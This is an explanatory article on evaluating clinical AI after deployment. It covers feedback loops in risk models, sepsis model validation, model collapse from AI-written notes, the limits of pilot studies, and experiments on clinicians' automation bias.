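When a model gives only two different scores, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, a positive result is a prediction of survival, which the model gives to patients with slow-growing tumours. With everyone treated, 600 of the 1,000 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 600 of the 1,000 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, the figures are 600 of 800 and 800 of 1,200, so the AUROC rises to 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, even though the new policy has caused 200 more deaths within six months.

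A higher AUROC can therefore accompany either harm or benefit. To tell which, the hospital has to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whom it treated before. The paper sets out all the combinations:

| Predicted outcome | Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
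| Desirable, such as survival | Those likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In every row, only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUROC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together. In the radiotherapy example, only the patients with the worse prognosis lost their treatment, so a rise in the AUROC means they did even worse.

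The complication example belongs in the last row. High-risk patients began to receive a treatment that nobody had received before, and the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.60 because they benefited. In this setting, the AUROC always falls when a treatment lowers every patient's risk and a hospital reserves it for high-risk patients. It falls whether the hospital has helped high-risk patients by starting to treat them or harmed low-risk patients by withdrawing their treatment.

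A model that is accurate before deployment can still cause harm. Whether it does depends on how treatment changes and what effect that change has, not on the model's AUROC on past records. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful, self-fulfilling models even with treatments that were ordinarily effective and helped patients on average. In some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

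### Why stable calibration can mean that nothing changed

The paper's result on calibration is more surprising. For patients with feature *x*, such as a fast-growing tumour, write *π*(*x*) = 1 if the hospital treats them and 0 if it does not. The change in how often the outcome occurs is then

new rate − old rate = (*π*<sub>f</sub>(*x*) − *π*₀(*x*)) × (rate with treatment − rate without treatment)

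In the complication example, this is (1 − 0) × (20% − 40%), a fall of 20 percentage points.

A model that was well calibrated on past records predicts the old rate. If it is also well calibrated after deployment, it predicts the new rate, so the two rates must be equal and the right-hand side must be zero. This happens only if the hospital treats these patients as before or the treatment makes no difference to them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

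That conclusion is too strong in one respect, because the formula covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the medical centre had instead stopped treating the patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained well calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects, which was the centre's original aim.

The proof also assumes that the model has one yes-or-no feature, so that each score belongs to a single kind of patient. Most clinical models give the same score to different kinds of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 40%, and a change in treatment lowers the true risk to 30% for half of them and raises it to 50% for the other half. The hospital still records 400 events, so calibration looks perfect even though every patient's risk has changed.

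The table of harms and benefits has the same restriction and several others. It assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that it now always follows the threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Sepsis care breaks the first two assumptions, since doctors treated many septic patients before any alert existed and now ignore some alerts. The researchers offer the table as a way to look back at models that hospitals introduced without a proper trial, and do not recommend using it to evaluate new models.

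### Telling success from decay in models in use

When a model's accuracy falls, the hospital has to work out whether the model has failed or helped. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes this problem in terms of how much more often patients with an alert receive an intervention and how often that intervention prevents the outcome.

The sepsis example from the start shows how these effects can look like a loss of accuracy. The model flagged 560 of the 700 patients who would develop sepsis, along with 930 who would not. If every alert led to treatment, and treatment prevented half of the flagged cases, the hospital would record 280 flagged cases and 140 missed ones. The model's sensitivity would appear to fall from 80% to 67%. The share of alerts that were correct would appear to halve, from 38% to 19%, because the 280 prevented cases would count as false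 alarms.

This is the simplest of the four situations in the surveillance paper, with a new intervention that only patients with an alert receive. Telling success from decay is harder when doctors were already using the intervention, and harder still when some patients who would once have received it no longer do. In the most complex situation, patients without an alert also start to receive it, perhaps because standards of care have changed or the hospital has installed another model.

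Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that success in preventing the predicted outcomes could help explain poor results from models in use, and cite a 2021 test of a widely used commercial sepsis model. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, that test covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of only 33%. Prevention probably explains little of this, because for a true sensitivity of 80% to be measured as 33%, the alerts would have had to prevent about 88% of the cases the model flagged. It is far more plausible that the model missed most cases to begin with.

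The sepsis system that Kopanitsa followed is a better test because it has figures from before and after deployment. Like the deterioration system in the same study, it came to overestimate risk for patients with high scores. Successful treatment of flagged patients could cause this.

But both systems also seem to have understated risk for patients with low scores. Alerts cannot easily explain this, because those patients don't trigger them. Something other than successful treatment was probably affecting the predictions too, which is consistent with the link Kopanitsa found to missing and delayed data.

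Some models show no sign of feedback soon after deployment. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* reports a sepsis model's first results from live use at five hospitals. Over three weeks and 1,896 patients, 98 of them with sepsis, its sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 94%, close to its results before deployment. Three weeks is too short to test the effects of retraining, but if alerts had prevented many cases, sensitivity should have dropped at once, as in the calculation above. With 98 cases, the sensitivity has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the study could have missed a small drop.

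The evidence from working hospitals is therefore stronger for the first half of the loop, in which alerts change care, than for the second, in which retraining on the results makes a model worse. The losses that Vaid and colleagues reported were simulated.

Researchers can avoid the bias by testing a model on patients whose care it did not affect. These can be the control group of a trial, as *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains. They can also be a group for whom the hospital deliberately calculates no scores, an option that *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines. Otherwise, researchers need to know which patients' care the model influenced. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that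 some hospitals do not record this, and that even a record of use does not show whether the clinician changed the recommendation or carried out the treatment.

### AI-written notes as data for later models

Risk scores affect the record indirectly, by changing what happens to patients, whereas LLMs that draft notes and reports add text to it directly. A diagnostic tool may use that text as input the same day, or a developer may use it years later to train a new model.

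A single wrong statement can do harm as soon as a tool uses it as input. One draft in the California study by Taylor and colleagues added an instruction to start aspirin. If the physician had signed it uncorrected, a later tool would have had no basis for distinguishing the aspirin from a drug the patient really took.

Harm through training would come more slowly. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an X-ray showing a small collapsed lung, which an AI-drafted report describes as "no acute findings". If enough such reports enter the record, a model trained on them learns to report similar X-rays as normal.

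A simplified calculation shows how omissions build up. Suppose a rare finding appears in 100 of 10,000 human-written reports, and each model mentions it a fifth less often than the reports it was trained on. The first model mentions the finding in 80 of 10,000 reports. If each later model is trained only on the previous model's reports, the second mentions it in 64, the third in 51 and the fourth in 41. If human-written reports instead make up half of each new training set, the number levels off at about 67.

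He and colleagues tested the extreme case, with no human-written text after the first round. They trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained a fresh copy on the first model's reports, and so on for four generations. The X-rays were real and stayed the same in every generation, and only the training reports changed. The number of different words in the reports fell from 8,186 to 94. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for X-rays that showed a critical condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

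The figures for individual conditions are less reliable. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the last generation reported a collapsed lung in 95% of images and also classified 95% as normal.

In a related test on 790 clinical notes, later generations of the model became more confident about AI-written text, but their perplexity on real notes, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 17 to 787. A developer who tested such a model on records full of AI-written text could wrongly conclude that it was improving.

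When image generators were trained on their own output, rare conditions disappeared and the share of X-rays that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%. A diagnostic model trained on those images would have fewer examples of women to learn from, which could widen the gaps in accuracy between patient groups.

He and colleagues measured these effects in a laboratory. They did not examine whether hospital records are deteriorating or whether AI-written notes have made any clinical model worse. The conditions were also much harsher than in a hospital, where people still write much of the record and physicians are supposed to correct the drafts. The models were also weak from the start. When two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries, they rewrote 57% of the text from the first generation of models, which was trained on human-written summaries, and 88% of the text from the third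 and fourth generations.

The spread of these tools makes some contamination likely. He and colleagues cite figures showing that 31.5% of American hospitals already use generative AI in clinical work and another 24.7% plan to do so soon. The harm will depend on how much human-written text remains in the training data. In the researchers' tests, using more AI-written text did not prevent the decline, but larger shares of human-written text slowed it. A quarter was not nearly enough for radiology reports. The last generation used only 43 different words, or 93 when the researchers first filtered out the worst AI-written reports. Developers can keep the share of human-written text high only if the record shows which passages a model wrote, and a physician's signature on a corrected draft does not show that.

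## What a pilot test can detect and what it misses

Drift and feedback can take months or years to develop, but a hospital may test a model for only a few weeks before deciding whether to use it. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, for example, describes a six-week test of a sepsis model in 2024 that covered 754 emergency department visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis. How much a hospital can conclude from good results depends first on the kind of test.

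### Five kinds of test

| Test | What happens | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Developers run the model on old records from the same source as the training data | Would it have worked for patients like those it learned from? |
| Another hospital | Researchers run it on another hospital's records | Does it work with other patients, equipment and record-keeping? |
| Silent trial | The hospital runs it on live patients but hides the output from staff | Does it work here, on data as they arrive? |
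| Live pilot | Some staff see the output for a limited time | Can staff use it, and how do they respond? |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or wards get care with the model | Does using it change what happens to patients? |

Kopanitsa distinguishes two tests on past data. Developers can hold back some of the original patients or use records from a later period at the same hospital. Holding back patients at random is the easier test to pass, because those patients went through the same scanners and routines as those in the training data.

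A test at a different hospital removes that advantage, but a good result at one hospital may not hold at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine American hospitals. The sepsis model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

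A silent trial uses the hospital's current patients, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that it captures variation in cases, imaging and workflow that past data may lack. Staff never see the output, so it cannot distort the outcomes by changing care, but the trial also cannot show how reviewers would respond to it.

A live pilot shows how many alerts staff have to handle and whether they act on them. It is much weaker evidence that patients benefit. If deaths fall after a hospital introduces a model, the cause may be a training campaign or a change in the patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* warns that before-and-after comparisons cannot separate these causes from the model's effect.

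A randomised trial, such as the Swedish mammography trial, can separate them, but it has to be large. Suppose alerts lower deaths among patients with sepsis from 10%, roughly the rate at the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied, to 8%. A trial that randomises individual patients would need about 6,400 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a sepsis rate of 7%, that means about 92,000 admissions. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and careful use of existing data before developers take on the expense of a randomised trial.

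Han, Acosta and colleagues found positive main results in 70 of 86 published trials (*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*). But unpublished studies may have had worse results. Maru (2025) found that nearly 80% of completed machine learning studies had disclosed no findings within three years.

### A silent trial that caught a failure

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto used a silent trial to test a model meant to predict, from early ultrasound images, which infants with hydronephrosis would need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly, and some infants recover from it without surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every few months for several years, and some children also have painful tests that expose them to radiation.

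In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report that the model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original scans. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on 523 new kidney scans from 150 children without showing the predictions to the doctors. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance.

The model's sensitivity in the silent trial was 100%, but only because it flagged every scan, including all 387 of kidneys without an obstruction. A team that counted only missed cases would have found no errors.

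The researchers first suspected a change in the patients. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61, and the obstructed kidney was more often the right one. Adding age and side to the model barely raised the AUROC, to 0.51.

The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEG files, which discard some fine detail, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before the model processed them, the AUROC rose to 0.84 with no new training data.

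They then retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial, on 711 scans from 202 children. The image-only version had an AUROC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%. It still flagged nearly half of the scans without an obstruction, but it was no longer useless. Because the first trial had also been silent, the faulty version had not affected any child's care.

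### What 2,000 admissions can show

A hospital can conclude from a live pilot that a model is safe only if the pilot had enough cases, typical patients and staff, and correctly recorded outcomes, and if the hospital goes on using the same model under similar conditions. This is true even when the model catches most cases, staff cope with the alerts and nobody reports any harm.

Take a pilot of 2,000 admissions, of which 7%, or 140, involve sepsis. The model catches 112 of the 140, a sensitivity of 80%. For a sensitivity *s* measured on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

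1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 140) ≈ 0.066

The true sensitivity could therefore easily be from 73% to 87%. At a hospital with 700 sepsis cases a year, that would mean about 190 missed cases at the low end and about 90 at the high end.

This is precise enough to rule out a severe failure, such as a model that misses most cases, but not to detect moderate decline reliably. If the model's sensitivity later fell to 70%, a second pilot of the same size would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. The pilot can measure false alarms more precisely because it includes 1,860 patients without sepsis. A specificity of 90% would have a margin of error of only 1.4 points.

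The uncertainty is much greater for smaller groups of patients. If a group accounts for 14 of the 140 cases, the margin of error for its sensitivity is about 21 points. The formula is only rough for so few cases, but an exact calculation gives a similar answer. If the model catches 11 of the 14, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from 49% to 95%. The hospital could not tell whether the model works as well for this group as for others or misses half of the group's cases. To reduce the margin to 7 points, the pilot would need 20,000 admissions.

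Real tests have groups this small. Of the 139 patients with sepsis in the six-week test, about ten were African American and six were Asian. In the second hydronephrosis trial, Kwong and colleagues reported a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup and took this as support for the model's safety. But only six of the scans with an obstruction came from girls, and one came from a child with swelling in both kidneys. Detecting all six obstructions in girls is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%, and the single case in a child with swelling in both kidneys is almost no evidence of the model's sensitivity in that group.

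Even a large test can leave some groups with few cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports a silent trial with 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The trial's "multiracial or other" category, which included Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, contained 36 cases of sepsis.

A pilot can also miss a rare error completely. If an error affects one patient in 2,000, the chance that it never occurs among 2,000 patients is

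(1 − 1/2,000)<sup>2,000</sup> ≈ 0.37

or 37%. The hospital would need about 6,000 admissions for a 95% chance of at least one such error, and someone would still have to recognise it. At 10,000 admissions a year, the error would affect about five patients annually.

Researchers can calculate how many patients a test needs before they run it, but many do not. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial AI for eye images and found such a calculation in only 22% of them.

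### Whether the pilot's patients and staff are typical

The results of a pilot can depend greatly on the hospital or ward chosen, as the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 at the University of Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many patients with little access to care elsewhere. The model tended to do better where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. In the Massachusetts trial, its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that piloted the model only in its emergency department would therefore overestimate how well it performs on ordinary wards and in intensive care.

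A pilot test's results may leave out some patients. Epic advises against using its sepsis model's scores in the first hour of care if a patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. They set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases, which is only about 42% of all sepsis cases at the hospital, including the excluded ones.

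Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also argues for local evaluation. Many published studies cannot replace local testing, since Maru found that most of them covered a single centre and that high-income countries predominated.

The pilot's staff may be unusual too. Staff on a ward that volunteers to try a model may be more interested in it than staff on other wards, and people often check more carefully when they know someone is studying their work. Pilot staff may also get training and technical support that later users do not.

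### The Epic Sepsis Model and what counts as a correct prediction

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had properly evaluated it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the 2021 University of Michigan study mentioned earlier, tested the model on hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63.

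Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, although it generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and most of those patients had already received timely antibiotics. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis; he does not accuse it of miscalculating. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and it could use signs that they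 already suspected it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much it matters which of a sepsis model's predictions are counted. The study examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and changed only which predictions it counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
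|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital that ran a pilot and counted every prediction would have found an excellent AUROC of 0.87. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and they often learn nothing new from an alert after placing such an order. On predictions made before staff had placed such an order, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. The model has fewer test results to work with early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop.

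An Epic spokesperson disputed the wider implication, telling Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). That is possible, because an alert can prompt a faster response even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, and the AUROC does not measure that effect.

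These results are for the first version. Epic used a different definition of sepsis to develop the second. Wong and colleagues compared both versions at four health systems, each of which had tuned the second to its own patients. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 for the first version and between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second. Between 7% and 14% of the first version's alerts were correct, compared with between 13% and 26% of the second's.

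The second version also seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before any order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the Massachusetts trial, the AUROC fell further, from 0.89 to 0.75, without the predictions made after the first lactate order. Excluding those made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference.

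Staff still face many false alarms. They would have to review or silence 21 to 35 of the second version's alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the model reduces deaths, and neither a better AUROC nor a smooth pilot can show that it does.

### Outcomes that are uncertain or late

Even a careful test can count the wrong cases, because the count depends on how the condition is defined. The Massachusetts trial applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same hospital encounters. It found 5,832 cases with the definition most common in research, 3,881 with one for public health surveillance and 2,366 with one based on hospital quality rules. The AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. At those case rates, a pilot of 2,000 encounters would contain 59, 39 or 24 cases, so the definition also affects how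 precise the results are.

The research definition counts patients as having sepsis only if they received antibiotics and had a sample taken for culture. If neither the model nor the staff noticed a patient's sepsis, the patient may never have received either, and then would not count as a missed case. In live use, an alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition and makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but sepsis rates at their four sites did not change significantly after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

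Other outcomes occur too late for a short pilot to record. A child with hydronephrosis may need surgery long after the first scan, and a cancer that a radiologist and a model both missed may not be found until the next screening round. Until then, the hospital would count the model's failure to predict the surgery or detect the cancer as a correct result.

### What can change after the pilot

An analysis of weekly performance in the Massachusetts trial found no drift, but the trial ran from mid-March to the end of August and so did not include a winter, when flu and other respiratory infections are common. Season may also have affected comparisons between hospitals. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the Emory Healthcare data covered August and September, while the Michigan data covered November to March.

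Longer tests detect more problems, but they still cannot establish how a model will perform afterward. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month silent trial of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in earlier validation. The researchers attribute part of the decline to changes in the appointments. One input was the reason for the appointment, and its most useful value was "None Given". Staff used that label for 13–15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but later for only 5–6%. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments to 5% during the silent trial, and to nearly 10% by the end of the live phase that followed.

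A pilot may also end before the hospital's chosen measure shows a decline. In Kopanitsa's deterioration system, the AUROC had barely changed after six months, although the predicted risks were already less accurate. A pilot that ends before anyone retrains the model cannot detect feedback from retraining.

Reviewers may also check less carefully after months of mostly correct output, or start to ignore alerts after months of false alarms. A pilot of a few weeks cannot distinguish lasting vigilance from the care that people take with a new tool. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 empirical studies of how clinical AI performs or is overseen after development, with limited evidence from live use and much of it from radiology. Some of these studies reported signs of automation bias. The studies of Epic's model measured the accuracy of its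 scores, not how carefully anyone checked them.

Finally, the hospital may use a different model from the one it tested. Al-Horani and Tadesse describe an FDA arrangement that lets manufacturers specify in advance what changes they will make to a model and how they will test them. This makes updates easier to control, but results from the old version may not apply to the new one. Published studies often don't make clear which version they tested, and only 27% of those in the review of AI for eye images reported it.

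Hospitals can also change the results through their own settings. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce their number. The AUROC across hourly predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. The researchers suggest that false alerts early in a stay had silenced later ones, closer to when sepsis began.

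## Automation bias: following the model when it is wrong

When a reviewer must approve a model's output, an error reaches the patient only if the reviewer approves it. One reason reviewers approve errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, instead of checking independently. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

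An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. With a sepsis score, a clinician could make the first error by treating a patient who has no infection after a false alarm, and the second by leaving a deteriorating patient unexamined because no alarm sounded.

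### Cancers the software failed to mark

Errors of omission leave little trace in hospital records, but researchers can provoke them in an experiment. For *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammography cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with commercial software that marks and scores suspicious regions.

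The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median reader detected 71% of these (about ten) when working alone and 39% (five or six) with the software. Readers could have matched their unaided performance by ignoring the absence of a mark.

Wrong marks did not mislead the readers in the same way. Another 14 cases had no cancer, but the software marked them as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these alone and 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall alone, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured them.

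Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women. Readers always used the software in the second round, so some of the missed cancers could reflect a general reluctance to recall women the second time rather than the software's failure to flag them. The eye-tracking data modestly support the researchers' explanation. On the cancers that the software missed, readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it. That fall of about 6% is small compared with the near-halving of detection, so readers may often have looked at a cancer and dismissed it.

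Taib and colleagues recommend setting the software's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. Readings would take longer, though. The median was 25 seconds when the software showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more.

### When relying on a model is justified

Following a tool that is usually right is not in itself a bias. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the software has marked the cancer, but it makes a cancer the software has not marked easier to miss.

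Whether advice helps on balance depends on how often it is right. Let *q* be the share of cases with correct advice, *g* the gain in users' accuracy on those cases, and *l* the loss on cases with wrong advice:

Net change in accuracy = *q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × *l*

An experiment with members of the public supplies realistic values. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person assessed 12 images with and without advice from an AI model, which was right about ten of them. When the model gave only its prediction and its confidence, people's accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on images with correct advice and fell by 14.6 points on the others. The net change was

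(10/12) × 8.6 − (2/12) × 14.6 ≈ 4.7 points

which matches the gain of 4.8 points that the researchers measured. These people did better overall because they followed the model, although following it also led them into its mistakes.

The gain disappears when *q* falls to *l* / (*g* + *l*), here about 63%. If drift lowered the model's accuracy below that and people kept trusting it as before, they would do better without it. The formula also leaves out longer-term effects, such as any loss of skill from relying on the advice.

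A hospital that counts only how often staff agree with a model cannot tell justified reliance from automation bias. If the model is right 95% of the time, careful reviewers and reviewers who never look at the case will both agree with it most of the time. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations should go beyond trust, reliance and accuracy on the model's own task, because these often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. To measure automation bias, researchers need cases in which they know the advice is wrong, and they usually have to create those cases themselves.

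### Physicians with AI training and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues planted such errors in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) and since published in NEJM AI. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, which covered how to write prompts and critically evaluate the output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice and conventional reference sources.

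Half the physicians received error-free advice from the LLM. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

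These averages understate the effect on the altered cases, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the raw gap of 11.6 points means that the second group scored about 23 points lower on the altered ones. On the same assumption, their leading diagnosis was still correct in about 62% of the altered cases. Many physicians evidently recognised the errors or did not consult the advice.

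The training did not prevent the problem, but it may have reduced it. Every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it did not measure net harm. Even the flawed advice, which was correct for half the cases, would have helped physicians overall if they would have scored 65% working alone, but harmed them if they would have scored 80%. The 14 points are the difference in scores between physicians given good advice and those given partly wrong advice.

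Some experiments that compared aided with unaided work found that people did worse with the software on the cases it got wrong. Taib and colleagues found this for cancers that the software missed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with unaided work.

An LLM in clinical use would also presumably make serious errors in fewer than half of cases. If physicians scored 23 points lower whenever the advice was wrong, and it was wrong in 5% of cases, their average score would be only about one point lower than with perfect advice. A hospital would struggle to notice such a small drop in its overall results, though it could matter greatly to the affected patients.

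### Whether a colleague's wrong advice would mislead as much

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from a colleague misleads physicians in the same way. If so, the trial measured how people respond to plausible advice, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for the result. The trial did not test this objection, because no group received the same wrong advice attributed to a colleague.

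Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. In two of the studies, clinicians accepted advice more often when researchers told them it came from a person. The reviewers attribute this to negative attitudes towards AI. Telling clinicians that advice comes from a machine may therefore make some of them more cautious.

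But the objection is more about the cause of the errors than the danger to patients. Hospitals use reviewers to catch a model's mistakes, and the trial found that trained physicians often missed them. That danger remains even if the physicians would also miss a colleague's mistakes.

The comparison with a colleague also overlooks how widely a model's errors can spread. A doctor who misreads a certain pattern mainly affects their own patients, but a model can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. Clinicians can also ask a colleague to explain a suspected diagnosis, and the colleague shares responsibility for the answer. An LLM can give an explanation too, but it may be a fluent justification of the original mistake.

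If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, the precautions colleagues already use with each other become more relevant. German breast screening, for example, uses independent double reading, so the first reader's mistake cannot influence the second before both have given an opinion.

### Radiologists given altered advice

Experiments in mammography have found that experience only partially protects radiologists against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the findings are. The radiologists also saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

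*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. As in the Pakistani trial, this comparison is between right and wrong advice, so part of the gap comes from right advice improving accuracy.

Pesapane and colleagues (2026), at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, tested whether it matters when radiologists see the advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with its advice, and finally with both the advice and a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model. The researchers moved 30% of the model's ratings up or down by one category without telling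 the radiologists.

In the second phase, this produced 360 readings with altered advice. In 180 of them, the radiologist saw the advice before making a decision, and followed it in 65 (36.1%). In the other 180, the radiologist saw it after making a decision, and changed a correct first reading to match the wrong advice in 61 (33.9%).

The researchers call the second error anchoring-related revision bias and use "automation bias" only when the advice came first. The broader definition used here covers both, because in each case the radiologist followed a machine's wrong advice. The errors after an independent reading are perhaps more troubling, since these radiologists had already reached the right answer.

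The figures do not estimate how often this happens in screening, because half the examinations showed cancer, which is rare in screening, and the researchers chose the error rate themselves. That rate could bias the result in either direction. Frequent errors may have made readers suspicious, in which case they would be more likely to follow a rare error from a tool they had learned to trust. But a shift of one category is hard to spot and does not always matter to the patient. For example, the two lowest ratings, "negative" and "benign", both normally mean a return to routine screening.

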